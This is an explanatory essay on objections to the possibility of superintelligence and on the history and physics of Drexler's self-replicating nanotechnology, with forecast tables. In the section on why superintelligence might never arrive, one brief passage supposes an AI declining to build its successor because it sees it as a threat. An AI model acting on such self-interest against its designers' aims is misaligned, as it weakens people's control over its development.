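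Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from "no guarantee" to "impossible". People also learn from a limited past and meet situations unlike anything in it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence means. If so, at least one physical system has the ability, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model. They need a reason other than the lack of a model to show that engineers can't do the same by training and selecting machines.

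Landgrebe and Smith separately argue against brain emulation on the grounds that an exact simulation would require the brain's equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This objection rules out emulation only if every particle matters. Chalmers guessed that people will be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of the system. But a person's life is also only one history, and a machine that behaved as one person does would be human-level AI.

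Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that machines are getting close. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Leading models first scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses code they had not seen, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the newer tasks are also harder, and that faulty tests don't prove their thesis.

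They predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with text sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because models already answer long user requests, nearly all of which are new sequences, and a score of 23 per cent on unseen code is well above zero. The milder claim that models are less reliable in unfamiliar settings is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that they always will be.

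In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith also argued that AI models can't emulate dialogue, because the speakers' intentions keep shifting. Highfield, who is no enthusiast, writes that language models appear to have easily passed Turing's imitation game. Landgrebe and Smith now grant that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully, but haven't softened their main claim.

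### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time it takes grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

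They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that responds appropriately a little more often than random guessing would:

P[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of appropriate ones, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink, but not too quickly, as the situations get larger. The proof has three steps.

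1. Start with a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Given a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers, decide whether some short program answers them all correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss.
2. Suppose the engineer has a fast method of learning human behaviour. Give it the puzzle's examples. If it finds a program that beats chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second does.
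3. The method would therefore solve the intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the error in the second step. The engineer's method has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples may look nothing like human behaviour. The proof works only if her method can learn from examples produced by any fast process. That is a far harder task, and computer scientists have known for decades that no method can do it.

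He showed that if the proof were valid, the same steps would also work with "human behaviour" replaced by "the labels of pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. They would then imply that no computer can learn to recognise those pictures, but neural networks have done so since 2012. They would even imply that no computer can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Computers can learn such tasks because real data have structure, and designers choose learning methods that suit it.

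Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site that reported on a talk by van Rooij, summarised the theorem more carefully, writing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make such assumptions.

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even with a method designed for the task. Predicting the messages people encrypt is hard in this sense, since no machine can do it without the secret key, but Guerzhoy says that isn't a natural or interesting problem. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

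The theorem requires a machine to do only slightly better than chance, and language models predict what people write far better than that. Their success doesn't strictly refute a result about how difficulty grows with size, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that real human behaviour is among the intractable cases. Van Rooij and her colleagues respond to impressive machines by arguing that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy" for human cognition. A decoy could still outperform people, though. The theorem concerns machines that behave like people, and a superintelligence need not behave like them.

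### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence isn't one quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are more intelligent than people. On this view, engineers will build many kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others, and there is no single scale that runs from human level to superintelligence.

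After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made the related complaint, in an article carried by IEET, that Chalmers refused to define any of his levels of AI. Chalmers's published paper does define them by comparison with an average person, the most intelligent person and a mouse, but these definitions help only if intelligence can be compared across such different minds.

Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the concept of intelligence. His new version requires two abilities. The first, *G*, can be used to increase itself, as in programming, where a better programmer can build a still better one. The second, *H*, is something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and for every level of *H* there must be some level of *G* that guarantees it. If each generation multiplies *G* by δ, a hundredfold rise in *G* takes log 100 ÷ log δ generations, or 49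 if each is 10 per cent better than the last.

This version answers the objection about measurement, but, as Chalmers admits, *H* may not keep up with *G*. For example, a brilliant programmer may be a poor diplomat. Chalmers's fallback is that a machine bad at diplomacy might still be able to build one that is good at it.

The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either. A machine that is far better than the best people at mathematics, law, engineering and practically every other intellectual field meets the definition, however much each field counts. Even if Kelly is right that being excellent at one thing makes a mind worse at another, a company can run many specialised systems together, so trade-offs within one system don't necessarily limit what they can do in combination.

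Scott Aaronson doubts a more extreme version of the third step. In *The Singularity Is Far* he accepts that superintelligence is compatible with all known physics, but rejects the idea that people could no more understand it than dogs can understand people. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other one, only faster or slower, so people could in principle follow a superintelligence in extreme slow motion. In practice, a day of its thinking could take a person many lifetimes to work through. Minds subject to the same computational limits can also differ greatly in intelligence. Chalmers made this point to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers could never reach superintelligence because they can't create a machine more powerful than a Turing machine. Mice and Einstein may both fall within a Turing machine's limits, and there is no reason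 to think Einstein is near the top.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment often appears in lists of reasons why superintelligence is impossible. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the reply the book prescribes and passes it back. His answers seem perfect to a native speaker, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

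A premise of the Chinese room argument is that the program performs as well as a person, so the argument can't show that machines will perform badly. A room that returned perfect answers about physics could design a reactor even if nothing in it understood physics. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone, for much the same reason that Drexler set consciousness aside.

Recent work on consciousness also separates it from intelligence. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) say in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. If they are right, a superintelligence might have no experiences, which matters a great deal for how people should treat it but doesn't affect when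 it will arrive.

### Never by choice or by catastrophe

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to superintelligence was that people or machines would choose not to continue. People may lose interest as it comes closer, or governments may ban the research. Cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, mostly shared Vinge's view that a ban would only let someone else build it first. An AI more intelligent than people might also decline to build its successor, because its designers made it unwilling or because it saw the successor as a threat. A single AI that wanted a successor might be enough to restart the process, unless others could already stop it.

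Disasters could have the same effect. Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, notes that earlier civilisations also collapsed, but that people can now do damage on a planetary scale and leave no survivors to start again. Prinz (2013) also lists natural disasters among the things that could prevent superintelligence. He also argues that if superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated worlds, people today probably live in one, and its creators will shut it down before anyone inside can threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would run unobserved, as scientists' simulations do now, and would pose little danger to their creators.

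A ban or a collapse leads to "never" only if it is permanent. If a worldwide ban has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. Someone who expects a ban like that, or a war that destroys industry but leaves people who can rebuild it, should give a late date instead of "never". To give "never" a substantial probability, a forecaster has to expect human extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a ban that becomes harder to break the longer it lasts.

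Surveys capture little of this. Grace's team asked respondents to assume no major disruption when forecasting HLMI, so someone who expects a nuclear war in 2035 could still answer 2042.

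## When was self-replicating nanotechnology expected, and what happened?

Many of the early dates for self-replicating nanotechnology have passed. In 1995 five specialists gave dates between 2000 and 2025 for a molecular assembler, and nobody has built one. Later forecasters have mostly named more distant dates, or none. Anyone who now expects the technology before 2040 has to rely mainly on AI to develop it.

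### Drexler's own dates

In his 1986 book, Drexler forecast assemblers in ten to fifty years, or between 1996 and 2036. Writers often attribute to him a forecast of thirty years, or 2016, but that is only the midpoint of his range. He also mentions thirty years in a passage on ageing, where he imagines a thirty-year-old who will be only sixty after three more decades of progress in biotechnology. He was arguing that such a person might live long enough to benefit from machines that repair cells, not predicting when assemblers would arrive. MIT Technology Review summarises his forecast more loosely as "in a few decades".

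In the first chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler asks when we will have protein robot arms that can handle individual molecules, and answers only that much work remains. Biochemists could not yet design a chain of amino acids that would fold into a chosen shape. Drexler thought this obstacle was smaller than it looked, because biochemists were trying to predict how natural proteins fold, while an engineer could choose proteins that fold predictably. Researchers took nearly forty years to overcome it.

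Senator Al Gore asked Drexler for a date at a Senate hearing in June 1992. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler hated making such predictions but had a stock answer, "that 15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications." Most listeners would take that as an estimate of 2007, though it is strictly a weaker claim, since people can be unsurprised by something they gave a one-in-four chance. By 2007 nobody had built an assembler.

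In 1993 he told Wired that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", a prediction recorded in Elon University's database. He expected devices to shrink to molecular size and a million of the day's supercomputers to fit in a pocket. The fastest supercomputers of 1993 did about 10¹¹ operations a second. A good phone in 2015 did about the same, so it matched one or a few of those supercomputers rather than a million.

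Drexler was also one of seven futurists who made thirty-year predictions in 1995. He expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of people frozen after death.

### Wired's five specialists

The best-known dates from that period come from Wired's 1995 poll, which asked about a molecular assembler, a nanocomputer (a computer with molecule-sized parts) and cell repair by tiny machines, among other things.

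| Respondent | Molecular assembler | Nanocomputer | Cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Birge, chemist | 2005 | 2040 | 2030 |
| Donald Brenner, materials scientist | 2025 | 2040 | 2035 |
| K. Eric Drexler | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 |
| J. Storrs Hall, computer scientist | 2010 | 2010 | 2050 |
| Richard Smalley, chemist | 2000 | 2100 | 2010 |
| Mean | 2011 | 2041 | 2029 |

Nine of the fifteen dates have passed, and all nine were too early. The assembler dates are wrong by one to 26 years, and the errors are still growing. On a generous reading, Hall and Drexler might deserve some credit for their nanocomputer forecasts, because the finest details on today's chips are only tens of atoms wide, but manufacturers still make those chips with bulk technology. Gene editing repairs DNA inside living cells, but it uses enzymes taken from bacteria rather than machines that researchers designed.

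Smalley, who later became the best-known critic of assemblers, gave the earliest date for one but put the nanocomputer a century later. If an assembler could build almost any structure, a computer should not take another hundred years, so he probably had a more modest machine in mind. In 1993 he was hoping to make carbon-tube "nanofingers" that could pick things up in pairs, like chopsticks. Drexler's three dates are within three years of one another, which fits his view that assemblers would soon build everything else. The mean of 2011 may therefore average dates for quite different machines.

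Reason reports that Smalley called himself a fan of Drexler at that time and gave copies of Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University. Within a few years he had doubts. In November 1997, Pescovitz asked him in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* how long it would be until the field took off, and he replied, "There's no sensible way of telling right now."

By then he was arguing that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to place atoms and too sticky to let go of them. He still thought a finger with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip could do the job. In the same interview he said nanotechnology would happen, but probably not through universal assemblers.

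### Later dates

After 2000 the forecasts spread out. Idle Words (2003), a blog, reported a keynote talk in which Drexler argued that a universal assembler would become possible "within perhaps the next fifty years", or by about 2053. If the blog reported him accurately, the latest date in Drexler's range had slipped by 17 years in the 17 years since his book. Freitas and Merkle (2004) thought it plausible that designing an assembler and building early prototypes would take one to two decades, and they put most other estimates at one to four decades. In the 2006 edition of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Ray Kurzweil allowed a couple of decades, which end about now.

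The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group concerned with the technology's effects, was bolder, calling a fabricator within a decade plausible, "maybe even sooner". GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a June 2015 review for the Open Philanthropy project, includes a 2004 reply by the physicist Richard Jones. Jones thought that date highly implausible even if scientists already understood everything they needed to, and he thought they were very far from that.

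In 2007 the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle published a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems", molecular machinery that builds other precise structures. Drexler later told GiveWell that past roadmaps and assessments had neither settled whether the technology was feasible nor attracted people and money to develop it.

GiveWell interviewed five people for its review, and they disagreed about dates.

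- Drexler said it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of starting a well-funded and well-focused programme. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also thought a government project could take as little as ten years.
- Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes, thought that researchers might, on an optimistic view, build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about thirty years. They would have no way to scale the process up, and he considered anything more advanced extremely unlikely before then.
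- Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the technology's particular dangers were extremely unlikely to arise within ten years.
- Jones thought that advanced machines were further off than Drexler did, but gave no year.

Nobody has started the kind of programme Drexler described, so his forecast of ten years from its start can't be proved wrong until somebody funds one.

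The economist Robin Hanson instead based his forecast on progress so far. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 post on Overcoming Bias, he guessed that researchers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, his percentages imply between 63 and 243 more years, so he rounded up. The method also assumes that people can measure progress towards a machine that nobody has fully designed.

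The table scores the main forecasts as of late 2026.

| Made in | By | Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Assemblers | 1996 to 2036 | Ten years left |
| 1992 | Drexler, in Reason | Major, large-scale applications | 2007 | Did not happen |
| 1993 | Drexler, in Elon University's database | A million supercomputers in a pocket | About 2015 | Did not happen |
| 1995 | Wired's five specialists | Molecular assembler | 2000 to 2025 | All five too early |
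| 1995 | Drexler | Assemblers, uploading and revival of the frozen | 2026 | No sign of them |
| By 2004 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in GiveWell | Fabricator plausible | Within a decade | Did not happen |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | Assembler plausible | 2014 to 2024 | Did not happen |
| 2006 | Kurzweil, in Drexler | Full realisation of Drexler's concept | About 2026 | No sign of it |
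| 2013 | Hanson, in Overcoming Bias | Full nanotechnology | 2113 to 2313 | Open |
| 2014 | Marblestone, in GiveWell | No dangers from molecular manufacturing yet | Until 2024 | Correct |
| 2014 | Moriarty, in GiveWell | Nothing advanced before this date | About 2044 | Correct so far |

The sceptics did better, but it is usually safe to forecast that nothing dramatic will happen within ten years. Marblestone therefore deserves less credit for being right than an optimist would have deserved for predicting the correct date of arrival. Several of the optimists also said only that a date was plausible or unsurprising. One miss doesn't prove such a statement wrong, but a run of misses over twenty years, all in the same direction, is hard to explain as bad luck.

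### Snodin's 4 to 5 per cent

The most careful recent estimate comes from Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate who did about nine months of full-time work on the subject. His *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) forecasts "advanced nanotechnology", which he defines as nanoscale machinery that can quickly and cheaply build many kinds of high-quality goods out of small molecules. The products must cost no more than about $1,000 a kilogram, and the machinery must make its own weight in products within about three days. The definition doesn't require the machinery to copy itself, so his figures are not forecasts for self-replicating assemblers.

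He put the chance that such a technology is possible at between 20 and 70 per cent. Assuming it is possible, he gave a median date of 2110, but he had no overall median whenever he put that chance below 50 per cent.

For 2040 he separated two routes. He gave a 1 to 2 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by then without transformative AI arriving first. For the other route he multiplied three guesses:

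0.16 (transformative AI by 2040) × 0.50 (the technology is possible) × 0.40 (AI then delivers it by 2040) = 0.032.

The two routes add up to 4 to 5 per cent, and AI accounts for well over half of the total. Snodin calls the figure "very made up and not stable". 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, repeats both the number and his warning in its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, so the profile is not independent evidence for the figure.

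His median also depends heavily on progress speeding up. He guesses that researchers covered perhaps 10 per cent of the distance in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90 per cent would take another 315 years, but his median leaves only 88.

Manifold's prediction market *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood far higher, at 41 per cent. To qualify, a system must get at least 99.9 per cent of atomic structures right and perform a million operations a second in a vacuum, and a 100-kilogram system must produce a kilogram a day. Snodin gave machines of roughly this kind a 50 per cent chance of being possible. Together, the market's estimate and Snodin's imply an 82 per cent chance that engineers will build such machines before 2040 if they are possible.

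The price deserves little weight. Only 13 people had traded, with play money, and the total staked was so small that one enthusiast could have set the price. A trader who thinks 41 per cent is absurd has to lock up a stake until 2040 to profit from betting against it. The question's wording may also push the price up. One of its examples of a qualifying system makes precise protein structures for medicines, and a lenient judge might accept something much less impressive than the strict criteria describe.

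### Why nobody has built it

If assemblers are impossible, every predicted date was bound to fail, so the missed dates are some evidence that they are impossible. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a person trusted the dates. Suppose two people in 1986 both thought there was an even chance that assemblers were impossible. One thought that if they were possible, engineers had a 90 per cent chance of building them by 2026, and the other put that chance at 10 per cent. After forty years without an assembler, the first should put the chance of impossibility at 91 per cent and the second at 53 per cent. The missed dates count strongly against Drexler's timetable but much less against his physics, which has to be judged on its own evidence.

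Technical difficulty explains more of the delay than the technology's advocates expected. Jones told GiveWell that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. Investors backed Don Eigler, the IBM physicist whose team spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, but the research didn't produce the advances they hoped for and the funding ended. Snodin adds that, since 1989, researchers had not become much better at moving atoms with microscopes like Eigler's. Nor had anyone used protein structures to place molecules precisely, which may be the first step on Drexler's preferred route. Researchers had tried to do these things, so a shortage of money can't fully explain why they failed.

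Drexler puts more of the blame on money and reputation, saying that researchers and officials "hijacked" the word nanotechnology to fund nanomaterials. Budget figures support part of his account. According to GiveWell, the American government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015, but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years, about a tenth of the initiative's 2015 budget, would significantly enlarge that field.

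According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, scientists distanced themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology because they didn't want the public to expect medical miracles they had no idea how to build, or to blame them for dangers they thought impossible.

But redirected funding can't explain why Smalley's date of 2000 passed without an assembler, because the initiative only began in 2001, and it could have caused only limited delay by 2005. Jones also argued that much nanoscience bore directly on Drexler's designs even though nobody funded it under his name. Redirected funding probably lengthened the delay, but there is little reason to think it delayed the technology from the 2010s to the next century.

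A better explanation is that the early steps didn't pay for the later ones. Reason sets out Drexler's argument that somebody would almost inevitably develop assemblers, because several routes led to them, each step would bring its own rewards, and the final prize would become irresistible as it got closer. Chipmakers have had such rewards, because they could sell each generation of smaller transistors and use the money to develop the next. But Snodin sees few commercial uses for the first steps towards precise manufacturing, however valuable the last ones might be.

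Drexler was right that protein engineering would be useful in itself. But its customers wanted drugs and enzymes, which work in water as flexible molecules. Companies could profit from these without working towards the stiff, dry machinery of his later stages.

A government could have paid for the unprofitable years of development, as governments paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Drexler wrote in 1986 that world competition was already pushing people forward, and armies had an obvious reason to want advanced weapons. But Marblestone told GiveWell that molecular manufacturing was not a known priority of any government. It offered no near-term solution to an urgent problem, and it had too many open engineering questions to suit the way American research is funded. Low military interest is therefore partly a result of the other difficulties. Generals would probably have been more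 interested if most chemists had told them that a rival could succeed within ten years.

The obstacles reinforced one another. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the idea in 2006 found it hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated the key steps. It recommended funding experiments that could demonstrate them, but scientists who doubted the idea had little reason to apply for that money. Snodin guesses that well-directed funding still amounts to only $10 million to $100 million a year, most of it for work with scanning probe microscopes, which he does not consider the most promising approach.

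### How AI dates drive nanotechnology dates

Drexler now thinks AI has removed the obstacle he identified in 1986. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024), which also appears as *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he concedes "40 years of disappointing progress" but points to deep learning's breakthroughs in protein engineering. He credits AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, and newer programs that design proteins from scratch.

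He gives no date this time. He expects a long series of steps, from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the work goes. He also describes AI as pivotal and physical technologies as secondary, which reverses the emphasis of his early career.

Anyone who accepts this can forecast nanotechnology by adding a delay to an AI forecast. Snodin's multiplication shows how strongly the result depends on AI. The table keeps his 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible and varies his other two guesses.

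| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Chance that AI then delivers it by 2040, if possible | Chance of nanotechnology by this route |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin) | 40% (Snodin) | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 12% |
| 90% | 40% | 18% |
| 90% | 80% | 36% |

A person who expects transformative AI by 2030 should probably raise the second figure as well as the first, because AI would then have ten years to do the work instead of two or three. This could increase their estimate from 3 per cent to more than 30, even without any new results from nanotechnology laboratories.

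How far to raise the second figure depends on whether AI can replace slow experiments. Drexler says existing simulation software can easily model the machinery he has in mind. If so, a fast AI could design most of it on a computer. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable collection for stiff molecular machines, so an AI might have to build and test many generations of them first. Protein design is good evidence that AI can quickly solve a long-standing problem when the data already exist, but weaker evidence that it can do so without them.

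The guess about whether the technology is possible also matters more when AI is assumed to arrive early. In the last row of the table, raising that chance from 20 to 70 per cent, Snodin's own range, raises the answer from 14 to 50 per cent. With his original AI figures, the same change raises it only from about 1 to 4 per cent.

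## Does physics allow self-replicating nanotechnology?

Every bacterium copies itself with machinery made of molecules, so physics allows at least one kind of self-replicating nanotechnology. It is still unclear whether physics also allows the kind K. Eric Drexler proposed, in which stiff, dry machines can be programmed to build things, including copies of themselves. No known law forbids such machines, but nobody has shown that the necessary chemistry works, which is why Ben Snodin gave a wide range for the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible.

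### Drexler's machine

The assembler that Drexler described in 1986 is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. It contains about a million atoms, enough for ten thousand moving parts of a hundred atoms each.

1. Conveyors bring in fuel molecules and small groups of atoms to build with.
2. A reader behind the box runs along a tape, a long molecule whose bumps encode instructions, and turns the bumps into mechanical signals.
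3. The signals move the arm and change the tool at its tip, which holds a reactive group of atoms.
4. The arm presses that group against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it bonds, and then fetches the next one.

To copy itself, the machine also needs extra arms to hold the work, equipment to process chemicals, a simple computer, and a tape with instructions for building all of these parts and the tape itself. It doesn't have to make its smallest parts, because those are atoms. Drexler thought this gave it an advantage over a self-copying factory of ordinary size, which would have to make its own computer chips. But the machine still needs suitable molecules from outside, much as a rabbit needs ready-made vitamins from its food.

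The arm has to work in a vacuum because its tools would react with any stray molecule. Freitas and Merkle show how a machine floating in liquid could maintain that vacuum. It builds its copy inside a sealed chamber, uses the finished copy to plug the opening while it starts the next one, and then releases the first copy.

The arm also has to be stiff. Heat keeps all atoms jiggling, and MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives this as the reason for choosing diamond, the stiffest material around. The typical wobble of the arm's tip is

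wobble = √(*kT* ÷ stiffness),

where *kT* measures the energy of heat, as in Landauer's limit. Take a solid diamond rod 20 nanometres long and 8 thick, fixed at one end. At room temperature its free end wobbles by about 0.007 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. A protein rod of the same size is roughly 300 times less stiff and wobbles by about 0.13 nanometres, nearly the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Cooling the rod to 10 degrees above absolute zero would reduce the wobble only about fivefold, so the material matters more than the temperature. A real arm would have joints, which bend more easily than a solid rod.

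Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes the factories that replaced his free-floating replicators. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's claims, which include placement of reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, a million operations per second for each device, and a kilogram of products in under three hours. Rintamaki supports the idea and plans to run experiments. He thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not for the speeds and strengths Drexler gives.

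The book also claims that such production systems could double themselves in under three hours. The factory version therefore still allows replication, since one factory could build another, and it depends on the same chemistry as the earlier version.

### How many mistakes a copy can have

If each placement goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* placements in a copy are right is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*pN*). The table shows this chance for a machine of a billion atoms.

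| Mistakes per placement | Expected mistakes in a copy | Chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

A copy doesn't have to be perfect if the design includes spare parts, and builders can also check for mistakes as they go. Suppose a machine makes parts of a hundred atoms each, with one mistake in 10,000 placements. About 99 per cent of the parts are sound, and it throws away the rest. It then has only ten million parts to join, so it can tolerate an error rate per step a hundred times higher than if it had to place a billion atoms one by one. But this requires a way to recognise bad parts, and nobody has designed and tested a molecular inspector for diamond gears.

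Cells copy DNA with roughly one mistake per billion letters after proofreading and repair, so chemistry can be this accurate. But they achieve this for one kind of molecule, with enzymes that evolved to handle it.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves the atoms around the bonding site as well as the one being added, so an assembler would have to control about ten atoms at once. Each atom would need its own finger, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the fat fingers problem. His other objection, sticky fingers, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

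Drexler replied to the "fat fingers" objection that ten fingers aren't necessary. According to Rintamaki, Drexler thought that about three atoms at the working end would be enough. The workpiece is a solid, so its own bonds hold most of the surrounding atoms in place. Microscopists also use probes that end in a single carbon monoxide molecule, which shows that a useful tip can be very thin.

Drexler answered the "sticky fingers" objection by pointing to experiments in which researchers had picked up atoms and put them down. In principle, a tool releases an atom if the workpiece binds it more strongly than the tool does. If the atom settles wherever its energy is lower, the chance that it stays on the tool is about e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*), where Δ*E* is the difference in energy between the two bonds. Limiting failures to one in a billion at room temperature requires a Δ*E* of about 0.54 electronvolts,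 roughly a seventh of the strength of an ordinary carbon–carbon bond. Many tools would fail this requirement, but some could meet it. Meeting it wouldn't prevent unwanted reactions with neighbouring atoms.

The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley still thought enzymes could control a reaction precisely, but they work in water, and he argued that a machine relying on them could never make the hard, dry products Drexler had promised. Drexler replied that his factories would use no enzymes and would steer reactions by moving molecules mechanically.

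Philip Moriarty partly supports Drexler's complaint that Smalley was attacking a caricature. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he says that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the proposal but also raised important criticisms. Moriarty thinks Drexler chose the system in *Nanosystems* carefully and cleverly, with the behaviour of surfaces in mind, but he has never seen why anyone claims that it would extend to practically every element in the periodic table.

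The finger objections therefore rule out only a hand with many fingers, which Drexler had not proposed. Moriarty's criticism is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the machine could make. A machine that builds only with carbon and hydrogen could still copy itself if all its parts are made of those elements.

### Heat, sticky surfaces and unstable diamond

Richard Jones, who made a different case in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the singularity, doubts that engineers can achieve radical nanotechnology by shrinking familiar machinery. Foresight Institute's *which ways to advanced nanotechnology* points out that the magazine's contents page described tiny medical robots as violating the laws of physics, but his article's subtitle made no such claim. Jones's *The future of nanotechnology* says the idea of machines that devour the Earth is probably wrong, but that radical nanotechnology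 could still bring great benefits.

One of his reasons is thermal motion, which blurs the dimensions of gears and bearings that have to fit closely. The rod calculation suggests that diamond parts can keep their positions well enough at room temperature, but a single rod is much simpler than a working machine. Jones accepts that the problem is easy to model and has asked for a simulation of something moderately complicated, such as a gearbox. That seems fair, since the result would either remove the objection for that design or show what to change.

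Another reason is that small objects have a lot of surface for their volume, so forces between surfaces that hardly affect a car engine can jam a molecular one. Proteins and other debris in the body would also stick to it. Freitas and Merkle answered in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that designers can put the gears in sealed housings and engineer the outer surfaces to control what sticks to them. Inside, two hard faces can slide easily if the spacing of their atoms doesn't match, because the atoms of one face then can't all settle into the hollows of the other at once. Researchers have measured extremely low friction of this kind, but not in a molecular gearbox.

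Jones also pointed out that diamond is unreliable at this scale. According to a passage quoted in the online discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a layer or two of carbon atoms at the surface of a very small spherical diamond crystal rearranges into graphite. Freitas and Merkle replied that most nanodiamonds stay diamond if something suitable, such as hydrogen, caps the loose bonds on their surface. A participant in the discussion gave the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice capped with hydrogen, which melts at 270 °C and can crystallise again without turning into graphite.

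Capping protects a finished part better than an unfinished one. To add an atom, the machine has to remove a cap and expose a reactive spot, which could rearrange before the next atom arrives, as Jones worried. Whether it does depends on the spot, the temperature and the speed of the arm.

Drexler himself was less committed to diamond by the end of that year. The blog post *Eric Drexler Renounces Diamond, Takes Vow of Poverty, Praises Fool's Gold* (2008) quotes him as saying that making diamond is "both difficult and unnecessary" at that stage of research, and that he would explain why pyrite (fool's gold) is better. If early machines can use other materials, diamond's instability is an objection to only one design.

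Jones also worried that machines that work only in the cold and in a vacuum would have almost no economic importance. This objection is about usefulness, and it is weak because chipmakers already carry out many steps in vacuum chambers and sell products that work in ordinary conditions. The restriction would matter for a robot that has to work in the bloodstream or copy itself in the open.

Freitas and Merkle called Jones's points research challenges rather than showstoppers, but that doesn't show that the problems have solutions. They also objected to his remark about 15 years of intense research, saying that diamond-like nanomachinery had received none.

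### Missing reactions

Smalley compared mechanical chemistry to making two people fall in love by pushing them together. Pressing molecules together supplies position and force, but the atoms still have to rearrange in the intended way. To add carbon to a diamond surface, for example, a machine would have to remove a hydrogen atom from the surface, bring up a tool carrying carbon atoms, let them bond to the surface, withdraw the tool without the carbon, and then reload it. At each step, the tool could bond to the wrong atom or the surface could rearrange.

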